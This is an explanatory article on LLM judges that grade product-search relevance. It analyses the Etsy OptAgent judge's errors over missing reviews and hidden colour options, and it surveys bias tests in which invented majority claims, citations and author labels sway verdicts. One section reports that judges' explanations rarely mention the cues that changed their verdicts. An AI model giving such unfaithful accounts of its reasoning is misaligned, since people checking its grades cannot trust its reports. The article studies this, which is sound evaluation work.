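# How language-model judges misgrade items by reviews, ratings and missing information

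## How language models grade products and search results

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades an item or an output in place of a human annotator. Online shops use these judges mostly to check their search engines. The judge grades each product on a results page for relevance, meaning how well it matches the shopper's query. Engineers average the grades to see whether a change to the engine helped. Researchers also use LLM judges to grade product recommendations and the choices of shopping agents, which are language models that search for products and pick or buy them for a user.

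Some of these judges' mistakes follow a pattern. In *OptAgent*, a study of search on the craft marketplace Etsy, Handa, Blincoe and colleagues (2025) found that their judge marked down an unreviewed listing of an author's books and a wine tumbler whose green version appeared only in a dropdown menu, although both were what the shopper had asked for. People disagree about how to interpret such cases, and part of the disagreement comes from what information the judge receives and which question it has to answer.

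### Why shops turned from human graders to models

Search teams have two older sources of relevance grades. *Judgments*, a documentation page for the open-source search engine OpenSearch, distinguishes between implicit judgments, which engineers infer from user behaviour such as clicks, and explicit judgments, which a grader assigns.

Clicks are plentiful, but they measure something slightly different from relevance. At Walmart, for example, shoppers who search for "lemon" often click on fresh lime, which is not very relevant (Sachdev, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Query-Product Relevance Labeling using Large Language Models for E-commerce Search*). New products have few clicks, and a shop that enters a new country has none there. Before the fashion retailer Zalando launched in Luxembourg, Portugal and Greece in 2025, its engineers used an LLM judge to grade search results (Ruangyam,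 2026, *Search Quality Assurance with AI as a Judge*). One run covered 1,500 groups of queries with 25 results each, cost about $250 and took three to five hours.

Human grading is slower and more expensive than model grading. *AutoRelAnnotator*, by Rokon, Desai and colleagues, reports that Walmart's three trained annotators together produced about 3,000 labels a day, at $0.50 each. Their replacement, a chain of models trained on past human labels, has since produced more than 150 million labels, which would have taken the annotators about 137 years and cost $75 million.

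Human labels can also be unreliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Miao and Song (2026) reviewed a small sample of 35 human ratings at the delivery company DoorDash and found 19 of them wrong. They blamed vague grading instructions more than careless graders.

Allegro's *Automating Search Relevance Assessment at Scale with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes one such switch in detail. Allegro is a Polish online marketplace with 13 departments, from car parts to groceries. About 30 experts produced more than 380,000 labels by grading pairs of queries and products in four languages. Two experts labelled each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. The team then wrote the judge's prompt from the annotators' instructions and used the human labels to choose a model. People at Allegro now grade the sample used to test the judge, and the judge does the daily grading.

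In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) describe preparing a search change for an Amazon shopping application in India. With no dedicated annotators and only a few days of engineers' time before launch, they had people grade the results of 100 queries, let a model grade the results of about 8,400 more, and corrected the model's errors statistically.

### From a listing to a grade

In an invented example, a shopper types "blue linen apron", and one result is a blue linen apron for $9 with next-day delivery. It has 2.1 stars from 40 reviews, and many of the reviewers complain that the seams tear.

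A program first has to turn the web page into text or images that the judge can process, and shops differ widely in what they keep. Handa and colleagues' program read the first page of Etsy results, dropped the advertisements, and collected each product's title, description, image, price, overall rating, first four customer reviews and shipping details. Allegro passes on only the product name. Its team tried adding the department and category, but removed them after seeing no improvement. In an earlier Walmart study, *Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment in Product Search*, Mehrdad, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024) gave their models the title, product type, brand, colour and gender, and sometimes the description. Walmart's human graders also had an image, and could follow a link to the item page if in doubt.

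That last difference is an evidence gap, a difference between what the judge receives and what a person can see on the page. Cutting fields can remove information that would bias the judge, but it may also remove information the judge needs. A judge that receives only "Linen kitchen apron" cannot be swayed by a 2.1-star rating, but it also cannot tell that the apron comes in blue if the seller put the colours in a menu.

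The fields then go into a prompt. The prompt that Divekar and Majumder print puts the query between one pair of tags and the "product details" between another. It doesn't specify what those details include, and it never mentions reviews. The model must write its reasoning, then a label, then its confidence, chosen from six phrases ranging from "About Even" to "Almost Certain". The label is Relevant if the product matches the query exactly or partially, and Irrelevant if the product is unrelated or complementary, such as a hook to hang the apron on.

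A prompt can also contain business rules that no model could work out from the query. At Allegro, a phone case from another manufacturer counts as an exact match if it fits the phone, while printer toner from another manufacturer is only "highly substitutable". When the team removed such rules and the step-by-step instructions, the judge's performance fell sharply, but removing worked examples improved it.

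The most common set of labels is relevant, partly relevant and irrelevant. The blue linen apron would be relevant, a blue cotton apron partly relevant and a linen tea towel irrelevant. Walmart has used a five-step scale from "Embarrassing" to "Excellent", and Allegro uses five categories plus "hard to say". Names alone give graders little guidance on which label to choose. *RAIR* (2025), a benchmark for relevance grading, criticizes earlier datasets for naming their categories but leaving the criteria for each one ambiguous.

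Finally, the labels become a score for the search engine. The simplest score is Precision@K, the share of the first K results that are relevant. Handa and colleagues code their labels as 1, 0 and −1. They run the same model five times at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random its output is) and average the five grades for each product. Half of a query's final score comes from the average grade of the top ten products and 40% from the average grade of the whole page. The remaining 10% depends on how much money the simulated shoppers spend.

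Allegro uses NDCG, normalized discounted cumulative gain, which gives more weight to results near the top. In a common form, with $g_i$ as the grade of the product in position $i$,

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG\ of\ the\ best\ possible\ order}}.$$

The formula that combines the grades determines how much a grading error changes the score, and in which direction. Suppose the first three results are the cotton apron, the linen apron and the tea towel, with grades 1, 2 and 0. The DCG is 2.26, the best order would give 2.63, and the NDCG is 0.86. If the judge wrongly lowers the linen apron to "partly relevant", precision@3 under Amazon's rule stays at two thirds, because partial matches count as relevant. The plain average on Etsy's scale falls from 0 to −0.33. The NDCG rises to 1, its maximum, because the best possible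 order is worked out from the same faulty grades.

### Match, quality and appeal

A judge with the apron's full listing could be grading whether the item matches the query, whether it is good, or whether someone would buy it. It matches the query because it is a blue linen apron. Feedback from forty buyers suggests that it isn't good. Someone would quite possibly still buy it, since it costs $9, arrives tomorrow and may only have to last one evening.

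In *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026), Chen, Chi and colleagues trained one DoorDash ranking model only on clicks, additions to the cart and purchases, and another on those signals plus relevance labels. When they ranked items by relevance, the first model's click predictions reached an NDCG of 0.812, while the second model reached 0.962. Some of that gap arises because a language model produced the relevance labels for both the training and the test. Still, the comparison suggests that clicks are an imperfect guide to what people asked for.

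Questions about relevance and buying are easy to mix. Handa and colleagues ask about buying in a separate prompt, but their relevance prompt still has the model consider price, the seller's reputation, reviews and delivery before it picks a label "based on how well the product matches the searched query". In a blog post, the OpenSearch project treats this mixing as an advantage, because human graders tend to keep to pure relevance to avoid overload, whereas a model can consider several factors if instructed to. Researchers also differ on what relevance includes. The definition in *LORE* (2025), which presents a model for search relevance, covers the user's preferences as well as the attributes in the query.

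### What over-weighting means

The apron's star rating is a proxy signal, information that may correlate with quality or popularity but is not the queried attribute (here, the colour and the material). A judge over-weights a proxy signal when, with the queried attribute held fixed, the grade moves with a field that the grading rule does not mention. In symbols, let $G(q, a, z)$ be the judge's average grade over repeated runs for query $q$, an item with queried attribute $a$, and a further field $z$ outside the rule. The judge over-weights $z$ if

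$$G(q, a, z) \neq G(q, a, z')$$

for two values $z$ and $z'$ of that field. The average is there because the same prompt can produce different grades on different runs. To check, one grades the same listing twice with only that field changed, which is a matched-pair test.

Whether a judge over-weights ratings depends on both its instructions and the query. For the query "cozy date night dinner", Miao and Song ask whether a restaurant's average rating is above 4.5, so a judge that marks down a restaurant with 4.2 stars is following their rule. With a query like "top-rated noodles", the user is asking for a high rating. Under Amazon's prompt, however, a judge would be over-weighting ratings if its grade for the blue linen apron rose and fell with the apron's stars.

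The Etsy prompt is harder to classify because reviews appear in its instructions but not in its definition of the label. The judge was allowed to use reviews if the grading rule is the whole prompt, but not if it is only the definition. The narrower reading seems better here, because the human graders whose labels were used to check the judge followed a rubric about how well the product captures the query and the user's intent, with no mention of reviews. The broader reading is also possible, and would lead to a lower error count.

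It also matters in what way a field is "bad". Three versions of the apron listing look similar and mean different things:

- The listing has 2.1 stars from 40 reviews. This is a low value, and it is evidence about quality.
- The listing carries the words "no reviews yet". The apron is probably new or sells slowly, and its quality is unknown.
- The prompt contains nothing about reviews. This is missing metadata. The page may have 900 glowing reviews that the program failed to collect, so the gap is a fact about the program and tells the judge nothing about the apron.

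None of the three affects whether the apron is blue. The same distinction applies to the queried attribute itself, where a missing field does more direct harm. Miao and Song found that their judge failed to match restaurants to "spicy ramen" when the menu item was plain "ramen" and customers could choose the spice level. A judge should grade a restaurant differently when its menu rules out spice than when the prompt omits the spice options.

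### How closely the grades agree with people's

Teams usually validate a judge by comparing its grades with human ones. Plain accuracy, the share of identical labels, flatters a judge when most products fall into one class. In one of Allegro's test sets, about 82% of the products are exact matches, so a program that always answered "exact" would be right 82% of the time. Kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

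$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The program that always answers "exact" gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Allegro uses a weighted version that penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so confusing "exact" with "irrelevant" lowers the score far more than confusing two neighbouring grades. Models with similar accuracy can have very different kappas. PLLuM 8B, one of the models the team tried, had an accuracy of 0.84 and a kappa of 0.17, while the local model they preferred had an accuracy of 0.87 and a kappa of 0.69.

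Correlation measures whether two sets of grades rise and fall together. It ignores constant differences, so if a judge graded every product one step lower than people did, its grades would still correlate perfectly with theirs.

Either number needs a human baseline beside it. Handa and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between their judge and human graders, which sounds poor until one learns that two human graders correlated at 0.53 with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.54. Such disagreement between people is not inevitable. The three annotators behind *KuaiSearch* (2026), an e-commerce search dataset, agreed on 93% of labels, with a kappa of 0.89. They had industry experience, training and written guidelines, and they had to justify every label. (The two studies use different variants of kappa and different products, so the gap is only indicative.)

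A high average score can hide poor results on part of the data. On that same test set, Allegro's judge has an overall F1 score of 0.88, where F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The judge scores 0.94 on exact matches but only 0.33 on "substitutable" products, which make up just 3% of the set and so barely affect the overall score. Rokon and colleagues report 89.1% accuracy overall and 79.2% on the 7% of pairs where none of their models was confident alone.

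These breakdowns sort products by label or by difficulty, so they may not reveal that a judge marks down new listings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 products are new and have no reviews. If a judge grades 90% of the other 950 correctly but only half of the 50, its overall accuracy is still 88%, which could look acceptable despite the errors on new products.

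## The Etsy study that recorded both errors

The two misgraded Etsy listings come from a project by Handa and colleagues to rewrite shoppers' search queries so that Etsy would return better results. A rewritten query has no single correct answer to check against, so they had a language model grade the products that each version of a query returned. They published the tumbler and the book listing in an appendix as examples of the judge's errors.

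### How OptAgent chooses a query

OptAgent, their system, searches by trial and error for a better wording of the shopper's query. A language model first writes five variations on the query. The program runs each one on Etsy and collects the first page of results, about 60 products. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap and fast Google model, then grade every product. Each copy receives the title, the first four reviews, the other listing fields described earlier and some information about the seller. After grading a page, each copy also decides which products it would buy.

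The program keeps the highest-scoring queries and makes new ones from them in two ways. Crossover merges two queries, so "green bridesmaid cup" and "insulated wine tumbler" might become "green insulated bridesmaid tumbler". Mutation makes a small change to one query in response to a summary of the judge's criticisms. After four rounds, the program selects the query with the highest score. Rewriting a single query costs about $8 and takes about 6,109 model calls, 6,000 of them to grade individual products.

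The five copies differ only in temperature. Handa and colleagues also tried giving the copies personas, such as "Michael", a 41-year-old startup co-founder who likes durable and ethically made goods. The model's output with that persona described an action figure as a direct match for the query, but added that a product from China might not meet Michael's standards. Handa and colleagues describe this as racial bias and decided against personas because of it.

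Varying the temperature makes the copies' answers differ at random, and averaging five grades removes much of that randomness but not a tendency that all five share. If each copy has a 60% chance of marking down a listing because it has no reviews, the average grade will be too low by the same expected amount with five copies as with fifty.

### The green tumbler

For the query "bridesmaid green wine tumbler", one result was an $11.90 tumbler with 4.8 stars from 917 reviews. Buyers had praised it as a bridesmaid gift. The seller offered it in green, but listed that option only in a dropdown menu, and OptAgent's program could not read such menus. Handa and colleagues class the tumbler as fully relevant, but the judge called it partially relevant.

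The judge's explanation covered the rating, the praise, the price and the delivery time, followed by an objection: "There is no indication that it is available in the color green." That was accurate for the material it had received, but the judge then concluded that the tumbler did not meet the colour request, when the colour was only unknown. Its three labels (highly, somewhat and not relevant) included no option for missing information, whereas Allegro's scale includes "hard to say". "Partially relevant" is arguably a sensible grade for a wine tumbler of unknown colour, but it is wrong for this tumbler because the judge never received a fact that was on the page.

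The reviews did not cause this error. If the judge had treated popularity as a substitute for a match, 917 mostly happy buyers should have raised the grade, but the tumbler still didn't get the top label. The reviews probably didn't save it from an even lower grade either, since it was at least a wine tumbler.

### The Freida McFadden listing

The second query was "freida mcfadden", the name of a bestselling thriller writer. The listing offered a "collection" for $3.50 as an instant download, with the author's name in the title and many of her book covers in the picture. It had no reviews. As with the first query, Handa and colleagues class the listing as fully relevant, but the judge rated it partially relevant.

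This time the judge found the match, and wrote that the listing was "highly relevant to the searched query for the author". But it also wrote that there were no reviews to show whether the product was any good, and that the shop's generic name gave no reason to trust it as a source of official e-books. It called this a critical ambiguity.

A person who opened this page would have found no reviews either, so the judge wasn't missing any evidence, and giving it more of the page would probably not have helped. For the tumbler, the judge was missing information. One extra line listing the available colours would probably have fixed that grade, but hiding the reviews would not. An engineer who blamed both errors on the judge relying too much on reviews would therefore leave the tumbler problem unfixed.

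Handa and colleagues attribute the McFadden error to heavy reliance on reviews, which is the natural reading. But the judge's explanation also included a reason about the seller, and a model's written explanation is an imperfect guide to what produced its label. One could separate the two reasons by grading the same listing again with a few hundred good reviews added, and then with no reviews but a well-known publisher as the seller. The study includes no such test, and none that removes reviews from listings that have them.

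### What the prompt asked for

The judge was instructed to use reviews, when provided, "to gain insights into product quality". Whether this wording caused the error is a separate dispute, but the prompt's three worked examples point in two directions.

| Query | Product | Reviews | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy energy drink | a healthy snack | 1,470, high rating | Not relevant |
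| House of Staunton Chess Set | a chess set of another brand | 3 | Somewhat relevant |
| renaissance-style necklace | a matching necklace, slow to ship | 500, high rating | Highly relevant |

The labels depend on how well each item matches the query, not on the snack's many reviews or the necklace's slow shipping. A model that followed this pattern would have given the McFadden listing the top label.

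The written reasoning in the examples is less careful. In the chess example, the sample answer lists "only 3 total reviews providing limited social proof" among the product's drawbacks, just before the wrong brand. It describes the brand as the most important problem, and the brand alone is enough to explain the label. Still, the only example with few reviews is also the only one with the middle label, which the McFadden listing received. No example shows how to label a perfect match with few or no reviews, and the instructions cover only what to do when reviews exist. The judge went beyond the instructions when it counted missing reviews against the listing, though the chess example may have encouraged this.

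### Whether the suspicion was reasonable

The judge's doubts make some sense as a reason not to buy. A $3.50 bundle of a living author's bestsellers, from a shop with no visible link to a publisher, could easily be unlicensed. Whether this seller had the rights is unknown.

Pirated books do turn up on Etsy. The Wild Hunt's *The impact of digital piracy on Pagan authors and publishers* (2020) reports that the writer Michelle Belanger found a shop selling downloads of books by many pagan authors, including one of Belanger's. Etsy apparently closed the shop soon afterwards. According to Etsy's *2024 Transparency Report* (2025), the company processed 85,591 reports of alleged infringement in 2024 and removed about 832,000 listings, and copyright accounted for 59% of intellectual property takedowns. Etsy had more than 100 million items on sale at the end of the year, so the removals amount to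 less than 1% of the catalogue. But that average includes mugs and jewellery, and the share may be far higher among cheap downloads of famous novels.

Shoppers are wary too, and Sataua (2026) reports in *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy’s handmade promise* that copied designs and fake "handmade" goods were reducing their confidence long before AI-generated listings arrived.

Reviews, however, are a poor guide to whether a copy is legal. 404 Media's *Fanfiction Community Rocked By Etsy Sellers Turning Their Work Into Bound Books* describes popular shops that sold unauthorised bound copies of free fan fiction for more than $100 each. Each shop had hundreds of five-star reviews. Pirated books can be well reviewed, so a lack of reviews is weak evidence of piracy.

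Reviews are more informative about the file itself. In June 2026 an Etsy buyer gave a downloaded novel two stars. The buyer thought the novel was excellent, but some pages of the PDF broke off after a few lines and then showed a link to another website. Someone deciding whether to spend $3.50 would want to know that, and could not find out without reviews.

The judge was supposed to grade only whether the listing matches a search for Freida McFadden. The human graders' rubric does mention the user's intent, and a pirated bundle arguably fails it because people who search for an author want genuine books. It therefore seems fair to lower the grade of a listing that shows signs of piracy. The low price and unknown seller might be weak signs, but the missing reviews, which the judge gave as its first reason, are hardly a sign at all.

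### The check against human graders

To test whether the judge could stand in for people, Handa and colleagues recruited graduate students and e-commerce experts to grade 287 items covering the rewriting methods and types of query. Two annotators independently graded each item as fully relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant, and they could open the product's page on Etsy. The two gave the same label 64.1% of the time. The correlation between OptAgent's scores and the average of the two human grades was 0.552.

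That is close to the annotators' agreement with each other, a weighted kappa of 0.539, but the comparison slightly flatters the judge. An average of two people's grades is less noisy than one person's grades, so it is easier to correlate with. Suppose a third annotator agreed with the first two as well as they agreed with each other. If one treats the kappa as a correlation, which is roughly right when graders use each label about equally often, that person's correlation with their average would be about

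$$\frac{0.539}{\sqrt{(1+0.539)/2}} \approx 0.61.$$

With 287 data points, the 95% confidence interval around the judge's 0.552 is roughly 0.47 to 0.63, so the judge may be about as good as a third person or noticeably worse.

It is also unclear what the 0.552 correlation compares. The paper calls the 287 items queries in one place and query–product pairs in another. The annotators graded single products, while the OptAgent score is for a query and reflects its whole page of results plus the simulated purchases. If the paper compared each human grade of one product with the score of an entire page, the correlation is weak evidence of how well the judge grades individual listings. The judge could misgrade the one unreviewed book on a good page while barely changing the page's score.

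The human study also does not separate the two kinds of error. The annotators could open the dropdown menu and the judge could not, so some of their disagreements come from different information and others from different standards. Handa and colleagues say the judge's deductions were reasonable in most cases, but they do not report how many of its errors came from hidden options and how many from reviews.

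### What one wrong grade costs

OptAgent's score for a query $q$ is

$$F(q) = 0.5\,s_{10} + 0.4\,s_a + 0.1\,n,$$

where $s_{10}$ is the average grade of the top ten products, $s_a$ is the average grade of the whole page, and $n$ is the simulated spending, scaled to be comparable across queries.

Suppose all five copies wrongly give the middle label (0) to a listing in the top ten that deserved the top one (1). The top-ten average falls by 1/10 and the average of a 60-product page by 1/60, so the score falls by

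$$0.5 \times \frac{1}{10} + 0.4 \times \frac{1}{60} \approx 0.057.$$

The loss is smaller if only some of the copies make the mistake, or if the listing is further down the page:

| Position of the listing | One copy wrong | Three copies wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top ten | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Lower on the page | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

The paper gives one explanation for each failure and does not report how the other four copies voted. The true effect of the two errors could therefore be any value in the relevant row of the table. It could also be slightly larger than the table suggests, because the copies see a short summary of each product when they decide what to buy, and a summary that lists missing reviews as a flaw may make them less likely to buy the product.

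These numbers are large compared with the differences the study reports. Across 1,000 queries, the shoppers' original wording scored 0.610 on average and OptAgent's rewrites scored 0.744. The strongest baseline, Best-of-N, has a model write several rewrites and the same judge choose one. It scored 0.720, which is 0.024 below OptAgent. If all five copies of the judge make an error on one top-ten listing, the score falls by more than twice that gap, and even if only three do, it falls by more than the gap.

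An error changes which query wins only if it changes one page's score more than the other's. Suppose rewrite A should beat rewrite B by 0.03. If the unreviewed book is in the top ten on both pages, both scores drop by 0.057 and A still wins. If it is in A's top ten and absent from B's page, B wins by 0.027. If it is in A's top ten but further down B's page, A's score drops by 0.057 and B's by 0.007, so B still wins. Rewrites of the same query probably share many results, so many of these errors will cancel. They matter most when one rewrite brings up listings that the other misses, and finding such listings is one purpose of a good rewrite.

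A single error has almost no effect on the score over the whole set of queries. For mistakes like this to account for the entire 0.024 lead, the baseline's pages would need about 43 more unanimous top-ten errors per 100 queries than OptAgent's pages. Nothing in the study suggests such a lopsided pattern.

The average has a different problem, though, because the scores that show OptAgent winning come from the same judge that picked its queries. In the first round, 97% of the improvement came from relevance grades, the part of the score where both failures occurred. A rewrite can earn higher grades because its results match the shopper's request better, or because they have more of the features the judge favors, such as plenty of reviews. Four rounds of selection reward both. Telling them apart would require people to compare the pages from OptAgent and the baseline without knowing which was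 which, or at least a second judge that had no part in choosing the queries.

### Which way judges err, and newer models

In both published failures the judge's grade was too low, but two examples chosen to illustrate problems cannot show which way a judge usually errs. On ordinary text search, judges seem to grade too high. Yu, Li and Zuccon (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that several models consistently gave inflated relevance scores to passages that did not meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence. Passage length and superficial word cues also affected the scores. A judge could grade too high on average and still grade too low on the small group of listings without reviews, which is another reason to measure that group separately.

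Nobody appears to have repeated the Etsy study with a current model. Gemini 2.5 Flash is old by now, and a newer model might handle the McFadden listing correctly. It would have more trouble with the tumbler, because no model can read a menu that the program leaves out. A better model might still report the colour as unknown.

But the older model is still in use. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) describes an advertising system whose production judge is a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra training for the task. The training raised its precision by 2.9% and its recall by 3.0%, and it roughly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at a fraction of the cost. These overall figures don't show whether it would still penalise an unreviewed book.

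Some newer judges also work from different instructions. In *RecoAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for shopping recommendations, GPT-5.6 grades a whole set of products from descriptions of at most 300 characters each. Under its instructions, missing evidence does not automatically count as a contradiction. The Etsy judge made the mistake of counting it as one when it graded the green tumbler. The benchmark does not test whether GPT-5.6 follows this rule on listings like the two from Etsy, and the 300-character limit could cut off the line that gives the colour.

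## The view that reviews and other cues should not affect a relevance grade

On this view, a relevance grade is a valid measurement only if it depends solely on how well the item matches the query. If two hundred buyers reviewed the Freida McFadden listing, it would still offer the same books by the same author. It would be no more relevant to a search for McFadden's name, so its grade should not rise.

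Another argument for this view is practical. A shop that wants popular products near the top can add popularity to its ranking formula as a separate term, with a weight that its engineers can see and change. If the relevance grades already include some popularity, the shop counts it twice and cannot easily tell how much it counts in total. This also hurts new listings, because a search change that ranks them higher scores badly, so fewer shoppers see them and they collect reviews more slowly.

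The McFadden listing is a single case, so it doesn't show that judges often break the rule. Supporters of the view can point to a larger body of experiments, in which LLM judges change their verdicts when researchers attach a label to a text without changing the text itself. They argue that a judge that responds to an invented label will probably respond to a review count too.

### Majority claims and fake citations

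An early benchmark, CoBBLEr by Koo and colleagues, included a test for the bandwagon effect, the tendency to side with what most people supposedly think. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that the benchmark found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, extended the approach to twelve biases in a test suite called CALM. A judge compares two answers to a question, then compares them again after a program has added a cue. For the bandwagon test, the cue is a sentence claiming that, say, 90% of people prefer one of the answers. For the authority test, it is an invented citation at the end of an answer. The robustness rate (RR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same. To allow for random variation, Ye and colleagues also measured a consistency rate (CR), the share of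 verdicts that stay the same when the judge receives an unchanged prompt twice. The difference between the two,

$$E = \mathrm{CR} - \mathrm{RR},$$

is roughly the share of verdicts that the cue changes beyond chance.

GPT-4o repeated 92.5% of its verdicts when the prompt was unchanged and 79.1% when the prompt contained a majority claim, so the claim changed about 13 verdicts in 100. The claim changed about 31 in 100 for Claude 3.5, and the other four judges were between these two. Fake citations changed between 1 and 24 verdicts in 100, depending on the model.

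Ye and colleagues also asked two of the models to look for sources of bias in judging prompts. GPT-4-Turbo spotted the majority claim every time and Claude 3.5 did so in 92% of cases. But both were among the models the claim swayed when they acted as judges, so recognising a cue as a source of bias evidently did not stop them from following it.

### Swapping labels between fixed answers

CALM's bandwagon test adds a sentence to the prompt, so the judge might be reacting to the extra text. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) avoided this by labelling both answers and then swapping the labels. It used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The labels came after each pair in the prompt and gave each text's date (1950 or 2025) or source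 (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown). The judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the Etsy judge.

Let $s(a, b)$ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text when the first has label $a$ and the second has label $b$. The verdict shift rate is

$$\mathrm{VSR} = s(a, b) - s(b, a).$$

GPT-4o, for example, picked the first explanation 72% of the time when that explanation was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950, and 42% of the time with the labels reversed, a shift of 30 points.

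| Label favoured | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Marioriyad and colleagues define the rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but they report net differences, which give only the minimum proportion that flipped. If 40 verdicts moved towards the newer label and 10 moved away from it, the table would show 30, although 50 had changed.

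They derive a ranking of sources from these shifts: expert, human, language model, unknown. The preference for human over machine authorship is well supported for stories but less so for explanations. The order of the bottom two is less certain. All four shifts of language model over unknown are net changes of five or fewer in 100 pairs, which could be chance even if every changed verdict went the same way (a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.06 at best), though all four point in the same direction. Putting "expert" at the top is also an inference, because that label was compared only with "unknown", using one model and one dataset. It ranks above "human" because its shift was 18, compared with 7 for "human".

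*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found much larger effects. It used the same design with more judges, six models in all, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives three of the shifts for stories, followed in brackets by the percentage of explanations that mention the label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
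|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0) | 16 (0) | 8 (1.5) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1) | 7 (0) | 19 (3) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0) | 45 (1.5) | 35 (6.5) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5) | 25 (0) | 74 (13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0) | 25 (0) | 65 (1.5) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0) | 11 (0) | 46 (5.5) |

With Claude 3 Haiku, the date label decided most of the comparisons. Gender labels had almost no effect on any model (−6 to +4 points), and ethnicity labels had little effect (−3 to +8). This difference between labels matters for the argument about reviews.

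### What a judge's explanation reveals

The bracketed figures give the share of a judge's written explanations that refer to the label, which Marioriyad and colleagues call the cue acknowledgement rate. In the first study, this rate was zero for both models in every condition. The explanations cited clarity, fluency or completeness, even for choices that reversed when the labels were reversed.

The highest figure in the table is 13%, the share of Qwen3's explanations of story verdicts that mentioned the author's education. That is about 26 of the 200 explanations it wrote for 100 pairs under both labellings. At least 74 pairs changed verdict, so even if every mention belonged to a different changed pair, most of them (at least 48) changed without either explanation mentioning education.

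A judge's explanation can omit a cue that affected its verdict or mention one that had little effect. On the Reddit explanations, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its own explanations and Gemma in 25%, yet swapping that label had almost no net effect on their verdicts. Qwen3 mentioned the date label in 57% of its explanations and Gemma in 46%, and their verdicts did follow that label, with shifts of 32 and 37 points respectively.

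Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, examined the judges' explanations. They had five small open models compare pairs of summaries, mostly two paraphrases of the same content, and labelled one as a language model's work and the other as an older program's. Under the simplest prompt, false labels barely shifted the verdicts in their direction, but the wording of the explanations changed even where the verdict stayed the same. The size of this change is unclear, because the reported distances would mean that the two explanations had almost opposite meanings, which is implausible for comments on the same summaries. When the judges were then given the true labels, they reversed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. The paraphrases were about equally good, so a correction may have been enough to change the verdict.

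All this limits what we can learn from the Etsy judge's remark about missing reviews. An engineer who searched a judge's explanations for "no reviews" would count some listings whose grades were not affected by the lack of reviews, and would miss any listing that the judge marked down for lacking reviews but whose explanation mentioned only a vague title.

### Whether newer judges still do it

Most of these models are old. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's twelve tests on five current LLM judges and two from CALM's original set. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. These models cost a small fraction of what an LLM judge costs, so companies may well adopt them for bulk grading.

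In the bandwagon test, the false majority always backed the worse answer. It changed the following numbers of verdicts per 100, beyond chance:

- 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3 for GPT-4o, the two older judges
- 1 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 3 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 5 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 6 each for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B
- between 3 and 27 for the typed decision models

The current LLM judges mostly resist the claim. Sonnet 5.5 rejected it outright in one explanation, writing "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy". But Sonnet still changed 6% of its verdicts, so one such explanation does not guarantee that the claim left its other verdicts unaffected.

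It is less clear that judges have improved since 2024. On the same kind of test, GPT-4o's figure was about 13 in Ye and colleagues' data and 3 in Lukassen and colleagues'. Lukassen and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature to zero and shuffled the order of the answers, whereas CALM always showed the better answer first. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from differences between the tests, and GPT-4o does about as well on this cue as the models of 2026.

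Building a cheaper judge can make its verdicts more sensitive to such cues again. Two of the typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B. The majority claim changed 26 of every 100 verdicts from Perplexity Decider and 27 from Clef, compared with 6 from the original model. Neither modified model gives an explanation that an engineer could check.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with fake citations, but all five current LLM judges penalised them. When the better answer had the fake citation, the typical current judge's accuracy fell from 67% to 31%. The penalty may be partly sensible, because some of the citations deserved suspicion. For example, one has Nelson Mandela commenting on a bird leaving its nest. Still, the results show that a cue's effect can reverse from one generation of models to the next, so an engineer who knows that a judge reacts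 to reviews still has to measure whether they raise or lower its grades.

Most cues changed the typed decision models' verdicts mostly when the models were unsure. These cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The figures exclude emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts. This pattern makes the McFadden grade more surprising, since a listing with the author's name in its title should not be a close call if only match counts.

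### Sales counts, affiliations and recommendations

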